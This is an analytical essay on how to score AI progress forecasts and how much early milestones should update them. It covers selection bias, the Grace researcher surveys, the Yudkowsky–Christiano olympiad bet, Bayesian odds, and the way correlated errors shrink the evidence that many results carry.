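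Sorting forecasts by how soon the events happened is also a mistake, as *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns. A calibrated forecaster's predictions will seem too late for the events that came soon and too early for those that took a long time.

Fixed-date questions avoid most of these difficulties because they are answered on the set date whether progress is fast or slow. We can then check where each result fell in its forecast distribution and whether the distributions were too narrow. Dillon found 16 numerical questions on Metaculus with clear implications for the speed or safety of AI. Eight results pointed to faster or less safe progress than predicted and eight to slower or safer progress, so there was no sign of bias. But only two of the 16 fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. Prieto saw something similar in the later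 Metaculus tournament, where results that fell short of the predicted progress were more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

### The 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Alexander scored the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He judged six of the median dates too early and six too late, and concluded that the researchers had been about right overall.

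Alexander could see that the forecasts had missed in both directions only because he included overdue tasks. He marked 11 tasks as achieved. Six had come several years before a median date of 2026, and none had come more than about a year late. Anyone who looked only at those 11 would have thought the researchers had underestimated the pace of progress. The clearest cases where they had overestimated it were tasks AI still hadn't done, such as beating the best human players at StarCraft and Angry Birds.

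Levermore (2023) used the dates to which the researchers gave 10%, 50% and 90% chances to estimate that they would have expected about nine milestones to be achieved by February 2023. He judged that ten had been. The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which worsened to 0.25 when he made every wait 1.2 times longer and to 0.24 when he made every wait 1.2 times shorter. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

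Neither scoring is precise, because the survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore allowed for that extra year, but thought the true number of achieved milestones could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Alexander compared the median dates directly with the dates of achievement, which makes progress look a little later than it was. Two of the tasks in his table, sorting long lists and answering factual questions, were achieved in 2022 and had a median date of 2021, so both would be on time if he had allowed for the extra year.

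By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 median dates will have passed, so scoring the forecasts again then would almost eliminate the selection problem. One of the four exceptions is proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, which had a median date of 2066. Given the open problems AI has already solved, that milestone looks about 40 years early. But the researchers had given it a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, and a calibrated group should expect about three of 32 milestones to arrive by the dates to which it gave a 10% chance.

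Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with a mostly new group of researchers. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that came before their median dates and none that came on time or late. The absence of late ones is not evidence, because he was writing in June 2023 and the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024. The better evidence is that eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals, so they had given each less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

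Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the survey went out. AI beat top poker players in 2019, and learned to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python programs in 2021. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the organisers kept tasks on the list whether or not AI had achieved them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that keeping the questions nearly identical lets the organisers track how opinions change. But if AI has already done a task, any future date is too late. Such answers suggest that the researchers hadn't kept up with the field or had misunderstood the question, and they are not evidence that progress sped up after 2022.

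That leaves six of 29 milestones achieved within about a year. If the researchers had given each a 10% chance of arriving that soon, they would have expected about three. If the milestones were independent, six or more would arrive by luck about 6% of the time. The researchers' actual estimates were probably below 10%, since most of their median dates were at least five years away, which makes luck a less likely explanation. However, ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the six, so the milestones were not independent. The 2022 forecasts were probably too slow, but the evidence is weaker than nine early milestones and no late ones would suggest.

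Alexander also makes a criticism that doesn't depend on which results came first. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to master the tasks correlated only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which it did. The median dates had also typically moved back three years in the six years between surveys. Alexander suspects that whenever researchers are asked, they partly choose a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten years. If so, the good result for 2016 may be partly luck, because AI happened to master many of the tasks that sounded moderately hard at about the time those waits ended.

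### News coverage and the choice of questions

People hear when an AI system wins olympiad gold, but rarely when another year passes and AI systems still can't fold laundry. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the general problem, in which people check forecasts only after extreme events, so even calibrated forecasts seem to have underestimated them. Forecasters then have a reason to exaggerate the chance of such events, since nobody checks when nothing happens. The remedy is the ordinary calibration test, which groups forecasts by their stated probability, whatever the outcome.

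Forecasts that are too early can also get more publicity. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that public statements about when advanced AI will arrive are probably biased toward early dates, by less than a decade. Anyone collecting predictions can add to this bias by recording claims that AI will arrive before some date and ignoring claims that it will arrive after.

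Another bias comes from the choice of benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies can now master within months tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Forecasters then need new questions, and they naturally write them about benchmarks that companies are competing on. A record made up of these popular benchmarks is a poor guide to areas such as robotics. The 2016 survey is more useful here, because Grace chose its tasks years before anyone knew which ones AI would master first. The focus on popular benchmarks doesn't by itself make forecasts too slow, because forecasters can see that progress on them is fast and allow for it.

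### Errors that selection can't explain

Selection can't account for all the early results. It can't explain why forecasters in the existential risk tournament predicted scores that were too low on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, because the organisers chose those questions in 2022 and the answers came on fixed dates. It also can't explain why respondents to AI Digest's survey were about right on benchmarks but badly underestimated revenue for 2025. Fixed dates make it just as easy to see when a forecast was too fast. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

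Questions about record scores are an exception, because a record can pass the forecast at any time, but we can't know that it fell short until the deadline. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the final answer for LiveCodeBench Pro can't be lower than the experts' 2030 median, since GPT-5.2 has already matched it. A list of 2030 forecasts that AI has already beaten will therefore contain only forecasts that were too slow. This matters much less for the FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2026, because Todd scored them with only about two months left.

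The researchers' median of 2054 for solving a famous mathematics problem is more exposed to selection, because before 2054 the only error that could show up is that the forecast was too late. Todd's own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, is easier to judge. The probability of an event by a given date already includes the chance that it comes early, so selection doesn't justify having given only 7% to an event that happened.

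## How far one early milestone should move a distant forecast

Some early results are still surprising after we correct for selection, and forecasters should give them some weight. How much a result should change a forecast for AGI depends on how likely it was if AGI is near, compared with how likely it was if AGI is far off. Even a very surprising result can be about equally likely in both cases, and then it should barely change the forecast.

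### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is simplest when we write probabilities as odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If *H* is the distant event and *E* is the early result, then

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds of *H* before × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*),

where P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of *E* if *H* is true. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The overall probability of the result, which measures how surprising it was, doesn't appear in the formula.

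In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025 and gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050. Those two numbers aren't enough to determine how much the medal should have changed the AGI forecast. The first two rows below show hypothetical ways of splitting the 2.3%, and the third shows a hypothetical forecaster who thought gold was fairly likely.

| Chance of gold | Chance of gold if AGI comes by 2050 | Chance of gold if it doesn't | AGI forecast after gold |
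|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 44% |
| 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 24% |
| 40% | 85% | 28% | 44% |

The medal doubles the AGI forecast in the first row but barely changes it in the second, although it was equally surprising in both. In the third row, the medal is not very surprising, yet it moves the forecast as far as in the first.

The less surprising a result is, the less it can raise a forecast. The new probability of *H* can't exceed the old one divided by the prior probability of *E*, so a result that seemed 90% likely could raise 20.5% to 22.8% at most. A result that seemed only 2.3% likely could raise it much more, but may justify only a small increase.

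The table also determines what should happen if the medal doesn't come. A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This is called conservation of expected evidence:

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*).

In the first row, failing to win gold by 2025 would have lowered the AGI forecast only from 20.5% to 20.0%, but in the third row it would have lowered it to about 5%. Anyone who plans to raise a forecast after a success must therefore plan to lower it after a failure, even if only slightly. Forecasters can easily invent these conditional probabilities after the fact, which is a reason to ask for them in advance.

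### The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known writers on AI risk, argued about how suddenly AI would advance, then looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano recorded their probabilities in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), before the milestone was reached. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%.

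If we take Yudkowsky's probability of gold as 16% and Christiano's as 8%, gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. An observer who started with even odds on which of them understood AI better would end at 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky, or 67%. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, moving the observer only to 52% for Christiano. Christiano said Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit (a factor of two) if gold came, and he himself would gain about an eighth of a bit if it didn't.

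A commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. Neither man had thought about the olympiad for long, so the bet mostly compared a few hours of thought by each. If careful forecasters who shared Yudkowsky's general outlook would have averaged 13%, and those who shared Christiano's 11%, the likelihood ratio between the two outlooks would be about 1.2, and even odds would become 54% in favor of Yudkowsky's.

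Christiano also wrote down how gold would change his other forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time, would rise from 30% to 50%.

The first of these changes doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Combined with his 8% for gold, it implies that he gave gold about a 12.8% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and 6.4% if it wasn't. Although he put the odds against gold at more than 11 to 1, he planned to only double his odds on transformative AI if it happened. (The bet also involves a factor of two, but this is a coincidence, since the bet compares two people and this compares two futures.) By conservation of expected evidence, he should have lowered his 25% to about 23.7%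 if gold had not come by 2025.

Yudkowsky was more interested in what the olympiad would show about how AI advances. In the 2021 exchange, he treated quick success there as evidence for his own picture of the future, and very fast economic growth before the most powerful AI as evidence for Christiano's. He admitted that this was a thin set of tests. Christiano expected to learn little about whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because theorem proving barely had a trend. He also expected to learn little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving.

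AI reached gold in July 2025, and the prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolved that December. But neither Google's system nor OpenAI's solved the hardest problem, which Christiano had given a 4% chance of happening. He had said in advance that gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problems, would change his forecast somewhat less. By his own plan, the medal alone should have left his 2040 forecast between 25% and 40%.

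Christiano explained his low number in a comment on the market shortly before the result. In 2021 he had at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within a week after looking at old exams. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well (he had been at the 2008 olympiad). He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked this forecast as the one he disagreed with most. A forecast that an opponent picks because it looks wrong is probably worse than the forecaster's others. Still, Christiano attributed most of the miss to AI progress in mathematics, which he judged to be near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

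### Which result to update on

"AI wins gold" leaves out details that affect the likelihood ratio. Christiano had thought the most likely route to gold was a traditional theorem-proving program in a year when the gold threshold was low. One commenter on his post, a former olympiad medallist, thought specialised solvers might have scored 35 points on the 2015 exam without being able to tackle its hardest problem. A gold won that way would have been nearly as likely if AGI were far off as if it were near.

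The systems that won gold in 2025 were language models writing proofs in ordinary prose. Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote, in the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, that the company had used general-purpose methods and no techniques built specifically for the contest. If so, the result is stronger evidence that AGI is near than a gold won by a specialised prover would have been, because the same methods should help with other tasks.

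Readers disputed this in the discussion below the announcement. One argued that proofs are easy to check in principle, so a training method could exploit that and fail on work that nobody can check. The same reader took the earlier success of specialised systems on olympiad problems as a sign that the problems don't require general intelligence. Another noted that many forecasts hadn't distinguished between a specialised system and a language model winning gold, and that the two call for different updates. A forecaster should update on the full description of what happened, including details the original question left out.

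Forecasts had already moved much of the way before AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Shortly before the result, the market put the chance of gold at 45%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces a series of median forecasts for the date of gold. The median moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, so the largest shift came three years before the medal. Christiano's factor of two covers everything between early 2022 and the medal, so only a small part of it is due to the medal itself.

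### A model for dates

A yes-or-no question about 2040 discards information about how early the milestone was. To use that information, we can treat the time until an event as its difficulty divided by the pace of progress. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction:

ln *T* = ln *D* − ln *V*,

where *T* is the time from the forecast to the event, *D* is the difficulty and *V* is the pace. The milestone and the distant event each have their own difficulty, but they share the same pace.

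Suppose that the forecaster's uncertainty about each logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the two difficulties and the pace are independent. Let μ_M be the logarithm of the milestone's median time, and let σ_M and σ_L be the standard deviations of log time for the milestone and the distant event. The correlation between the two log times is then

ρ = Var(ln *V*) / (σ_M σ_L).

When the milestone arrives at time *t*, the logarithm of the distant event's median time shifts by

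ρ σ_L (ln *t* − μ_M) / σ_M.

Suppose a milestone with a median of 8 years arrives after 3, and a distant event has a median of 30 years. Let σ_M be 0.6 and σ_L be 0.8. The milestone came 1.63 standard deviations early, and the forecaster would have given about a 5% chance of it arriving that early or earlier. The table shows the updated distant forecast for a weak link and for a strong one. All times run from the date of the original forecast, so three years have already passed.

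| | Before the milestone | After, with ρ = 0.2 | After, with ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for the distant event | 30 years | 23 years | 14 years |
| 90% interval | 8 to 112 years | 6 to 84 years | 5 to 39 years |
| Chance within 15 years | 19% | 29% | 56% |

The same surprise moves the median 7 years earlier if the link is weak and 16 years earlier if it is strong. The likelihood ratio for the event coming within 15 years is about 1.7 with the weak link and about 5.2 with the strong one. The interval stays very wide in both cases.

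The multiplier ρσ_L/σ_M equals the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about the milestone (measured as variance) that came from not knowing the pace. If this share is *k*, the new median is 30 × (3/8)^*k* years. The share is 27% with ρ = 0.2 and 80% with ρ = 0.6. The distant median would shrink in the same proportion as the milestone, to 11 years, if all the uncertainty had been about pace, and would stay at 30 if none of it had been. A forecaster can therefore roughly judge *k* by asking whether, before the result, they were mainly unsure how fast AI would progress or how hard this particular task was.

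The formula also applies when a milestone arrives late. If it took 16 years instead of 8, the distant median would move to 36 years with the weak link and 52 with the strong one.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured ρ for AGI, but we can work out the value that a forecaster's probabilities imply. Christiano gave an 8% chance to a gold medal and a 25% chance to transformative AI by 2040, and he planned to raise the second to 40% if the gold medal came. If his forecasts for the log dates followed bell curves, they imply a ρ of about 0.23, close to the weak link in the table. Someone who thinks mathematics contests have more in common with the rest of AI progress should have planned a larger update.

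### Where the model fails

One assumption is that the pace, though unknown, stays constant. If forecasters already expect progress to accelerate, a faster start matters less, because they expect most of the work to happen late in the period. With a constant pace, progress 30% faster than expected brings a date 30 years away forward by about 7 years. If forecasters already expected the pace to grow 10% a year, the same 30% brings the date forward by only about two and a half years. An early milestone could instead mean that the pace is growing faster than expected, which could move the distant date much more. Forecasters can't easily tell from one result whether progress started faster or its pace is growing faster.

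The model also assumes that a milestone is evidence of the pace of progress but doesn't affect it. That is reasonable for olympiad gold, which didn't directly speed up much AI research, but less so for programming, because AI that writes software can help build the next AI. Milestones like that should move the distant date by more than the formula implies.

The distant event may also depend on things that AI's pace doesn't affect. Suppose 10 of the 30 years go to building factories, changing laws and persuading people to use the technology, and only the other 20 shrink when AI progresses faster. In the strong-link case, the pace turned out to be about 2.2 times what the forecaster expected, so the 20 years become 9 and the median falls to 19 years instead of 14. A question that resolves when a particular philosopher affirms that AGI exists includes some of this delay.

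### When the benchmark was easier than it looked

Forecasters often learn more about a benchmark after AI has mastered it. Suppose the forecaster with the strong link, whose median is now 14 years, finds out exactly how hard the milestone was. At the expected pace, it would have taken 5 years, not the 8 the forecaster had assumed. It took 3, so progress was 5/3 as fast as expected, and the distant median becomes 30 × 3/5 = 18 years. Learning that the benchmark was easier has reversed 4 years of the original 16-year reduction. If the milestone would have taken only 3 years at the expected pace, progress was no faster than expected, and the median returns to 30 years.

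The same discovery would move the forecaster with the weak link in the opposite direction, from 23 years to 18. That forecaster had already attributed most of the surprise to an easy benchmark, in effect assuming that it would take about 3.9 years at the expected pace. The actual figure of 5 years means the benchmark was harder than assumed, so faster progress explains more of the early arrival. Discovering that a benchmark was easy is therefore a reason to reverse an update only if the forecaster hadn't already allowed for it.

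Christiano's 8% partly allowed for an easy exam, because it included the chance that one of the exams would suit a machine. The easy problems of 2025 therefore excuse him less than they would someone who had assumed a typical exam. Epoch AI argued that the problems were too easy to reveal new abilities, but it did find one real advance. The systems produced five proofs without a logical gap, with only one submission for each problem. That kind of reliability may be better evidence about distant forecasts than the difficulty of the problems, because so much useful work depends on it.

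### Evidence for a general ability

If one general ability drives most benchmark scores, an early result on any benchmark is a sign of faster progress on all of them, and ρ should be high. Models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks from different categories agreed almost as well (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

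Benchmarks that imitate paid work are especially relevant to distant forecasts. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 12 benchmarks, including four that test professional tasks or multi-step use of software tools. Across the 96 model configurations scored on every benchmark, these four economic tests correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they formed no separate factor. This suggests that a model's exam results help predict its performance on simulated work. But three factors predicted the economic scores modestly better than one did, at least with the best-fitting methods, so a single measure of ability omits some relevant information.

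Benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions, any two benchmarks will therefore correlate if we compare models released years apart. Release date explained about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. After Zhu adjusted for it, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell by 15 percentage points from 74.5%. The rest of the agreement is more useful for forecasting, because it means a model ahead of its time on one test tends to be ahead on others.

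Similar test formats can also make benchmark scores correlate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. This is not necessarily a sign of general ability, because in some cases benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

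The pattern has exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge, though based on few models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found signs of a second, much smaller dimension, on which models that do well on agentic tasks do worse at vision and mathematics. If this dimension is real, an early result in mathematics is weaker evidence about agentic ability than the overall correlations suggest.

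These correlations measure whether the same AI models do well on two tests, while ρ in the model for dates measures whether two milestones are likely to arrive early together. One of those milestones may require a score far above anything current AI models achieve, or something no benchmark tests. A correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks supports the idea of a shared pace, but it would be a mistake to use 0.73 as ρ.

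### From benchmarks to work and the economy

An early benchmark result affects a forecast of economic change through at least two links, one from the benchmark to useful work and another from useful work to the economy. If the benchmark is informative about the economy only through useful work, the overall correlation is the product of the two links' correlations, so it is weaker than either. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In the earlier example, this would lower the distant median from 30 years to 20, whereas a direct link of 0.6 would lower it to 14.

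The best-known argument that the links are weak is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and other general technologies did. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a critical newsletter post, says their camp believes humans are already near the limit of possible performance in most fields, with chess and mathematics as exceptions. If that is right, AI could do extremely well at mathematics whether or not it was about to transform the economy, so the likelihood ratio for olympiad gold would be close to 1.

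AGI Friday takes the opposite view, that chess, mathematics and programming are early signs of what will happen in most other fields. But the same post also shows how a good score can be weak evidence about situations the test rarely includes. Its author had used the public crash records of Tesla's driverless taxis to judge how safe the family's own Tesla was. The family's car then reversed into a concrete pillar. The taxis mostly pull over at the kerb and seldom park, so their records contained little about parking.

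In mathematics, contest success turned out to be strongly linked to useful work. After the 2025 olympiad, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled that, despite his own gold medal, he was in no position to help researchers when he arrived at Cambridge as a student. Mowshowitz quotes him along with another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem while good research takes months or years. These were sensible reasons to expect a delay, and both men left open how long it would be. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came only 14 months after the 2025 medal.

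Progress elsewhere has been less even. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, predicted what AI could do in five areas by the end of the year. She checked the predictions in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, and several systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's olympiad. Progress in video and logistics was roughly on schedule. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which she had given about a 20% chance.

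Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she didn't think this should automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme events. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. In the model's terms, she suspected that part of the surprise came from the difficulty of her tasks rather than the pace. Her results support that, since a faster shared pace alone would have brought logistics forward along with mathematics.

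Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly separates the two kinds of forecast. Its author came to expect that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check. The author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%, a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. The evidence changed forecasts dramatically for tasks like those observed and moderately for research as a whole, which also includes work that is hard to check.

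A mathematics milestone is even weaker evidence about economic growth, because its effect may be small or hard to estimate. The startup Mechanize argued after the olympiad that automating mathematics would be worth less than 1% as much as automating software engineering. Mowshowitz replied that what people pay for a task today is a poor guide to its value once it becomes cheap, because they may then do far more of it. AI companies' revenue measures economic impact more directly than any test score, but even its rapid growth has had no large effect on total output so far.

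Benchmark results bear even less directly on forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose a medal raised the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2070 by ten percentage points, which would be a large update from one result. Even if AGI arrives by then, they put the chance of extinction only a little above 1.5%. If the medal changed only their forecast of when AGI arrives, their extinction forecast should therefore rise by at most about 0.15 percentage points, from 0.38% to 0.53%. A medal could also change beliefs about how AGI arrives, as in Christiano's planned update on hard takeoff. Someone who thinks a sudden takeoff is more dangerous would then have a second reason to raise the forecast.

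## Why several early milestones may count as one

When AI passes ten milestones early in the same year, the ten forecasts have usually gone wrong for overlapping reasons. One new training method can raise scores on many tests at once, and a forecaster who didn't expect it will have predicted dates that are too late for all of them. Updating on each milestone in turn would then count the same mistake several times.

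### Why forecasts miss together

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which it had trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Besides its jump on FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who had forecast steady progress on both benchmarks would have been wrong about both because of one announcement. The best score on RE-Bench, however, hardly moved.

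Forecasters also carry their beliefs from one question to the next. Doubts about company reporting lowered AI Digest respondents' Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI suspects they also lowered the respondents' forecast for OpenAI's rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But the same doubts should have affected the forecasts for OpenAI's other ratings, and respondents got two of those right. Epoch AI therefore puts more weight on a separate mistake, which is that respondents misjudged how much AI could help people with little training. The Cybench and risk-rating misses probably shared only part of their cause.

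Pooling forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters make. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because individual errors partly cancelled. Even so, the median forecasts didn't beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

AI forecasters may not be independent of one another. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement would strongly support a forecast in that range if the three had worked independently. But companies usually build such systems on one of a few leading language models, and the systems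 search the same web.

Results can also depend on the same measurements. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines 71 quantitative results about AI progress and finds that 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the collection is as concentrated as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources (1 divided by the sum of the squares of each source's share). The 52 measurements rely on the same tasks and the same statistical model, so a flaw in either could affect them all.

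A new version of a test can have a similar effect. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on two versions of its task collection. When one system's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Forecasts extrapolated from the old version could therefore look too slow on every question that used the new one, even if AI had progressed exactly as expected.

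### The effective number of results

We can estimate how much a set of correlated results is worth by asking how many independent results would carry as much information. Suppose *n* forecast errors each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent errors would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of results:

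*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten results with a correlation of *r* = 0.6 count as *m* = 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent results. Adding more helps very little, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. At this correlation, even a thousand results count as less than 1.7.

Correlation between milestones can greatly change a distant forecast. Suppose each of ten early milestones, taken alone, would double the odds of AGI by some date. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With a correlation of 0.6, they would multiply the odds by about 3 (2 to the power of 1.56). The table shows the resulting forecasts for someone who started at 20%.

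| Correlation between errors | Effective number of results | Odds multiplied by | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 35% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which many people would ignore, reduces the value of the ten results by almost half. A few varied results can therefore provide more evidence than many similar ones. Two early results with a correlation of 0.1 count as 1.8 independent ones, slightly more than ten results with a correlation of 0.6.

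These figures assume that the results are normally distributed signals of the same strength, and that every pair is equally correlated. If one result is much stronger than the others, it may provide nearly all the evidence, and a weaker result that is highly correlated with it may add nothing.

The formula uses the correlation that remains once we know whether AGI will arrive by the date in question. If milestones come early together because AGI is near, we shouldn't discount that, because it is what we want to learn from them. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts. Correlations between models' benchmark scores can't substitute for it, because two benchmarks can rank AI models identically even if forecasters' errors about the two benchmarks are unrelated.

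### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

The best evidence on how forecast errors cluster comes from a cash-prize tournament that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers in various fields, and economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away.

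Prieto took the crowd's forecast when each question closed and found the percentile at which the outcome fell. He reversed the percentiles for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the spread of percentiles and the even spread that an unbiased forecaster would produce. Across all 69 resolved questions, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, so the pooled set showed no bias.

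That result hid errors in opposite directions. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. It had also overestimated the economic indicators, but by little enough that chance could explain the error.

Prieto tested the differences between categories by comparing confidence intervals and running a regression. The 95% confidence interval for the average percentile on benchmarks did not overlap with those for computing power and papers, and overlapped with the one for economics by only two percentage points. In the regression, each of the other three categories had a lower average than benchmarks, with p-values below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large less than 1% of the time.

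But those calculations treat each question as independent. Suppose there were 20 benchmark questions and their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Together they would give only as much information as three independent questions, and the true margin of error on their average would be 2.6 times the calculated one. A bias that seemed to be three standard errors from zero would really be only a little over one standard error away, and could easily be due to chance.

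Prieto was also cautious about the pattern because some of the measures may have little to do with AI. One ranked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lack the graphics chips AI relies on. Counts of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, when AI and the attention it received were quite different.

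He saw no obvious common cause behind the biggest surprises overall, but the largest misses on computing power probably shared one. The price of graphics chips jumped, most likely because of pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. That jump could make several forecasts look too optimistic about AI without being evidence of how fast AI research was moving.

Later forecasting records only partly repeat the tournament's pattern. Benchmark forecasts were about right for 2025 but often underestimated progress in 2026. Economic forecasts have missed revenue by a wide margin, but Todd found no large misses so far on output or jobs. Respondents to AI Digest's survey overestimated public concern, which fits the tournament's finding that benchmarks moved faster than attention to AI.

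Errors also grouped by subject in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Nardo credits such successes to taking steady trends on logarithmic graphs seriously, a method that is hard to apply to politics.

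So errors seem to cluster by subject, but their direction within a subject can change. A forecaster who had learned from the tournament to lower every economic forecast would have done even worse on revenue.

### Opposite errors on climate technology

Participants in the existential risk tournament underestimated progress on all four AI questions but overestimated it on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts' climate forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. The experts' median forecast for the price of hydrogen was $3.50 per kilogram, less than half the actual price, and they expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide as the machines did.

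These opposite errors could mean that the forecasters underestimate AI in particular. They could also mean that the forecasters have no consistent bias and were surprised once by AI and once by climate technology.

The four AI results that point to underestimation had common causes. The two climate results that point the other way probably did too, since both technologies need cheap clean electricity and expensive new plants. With a correlation of 0.6 within each group, the four AI results count as 1.4 independent ones and the two climate results count as 1.25, which is close to one surprise in each direction rather than a clear majority for underestimation.

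### When the shared cause also affects AGI

Correlated errors make it harder to show that a forecaster is biased. If ten forecasts have accurate medians and independent errors, nine or more will resolve early only about 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, that happens about 22% of the time, even though the forecaster is unbiased.

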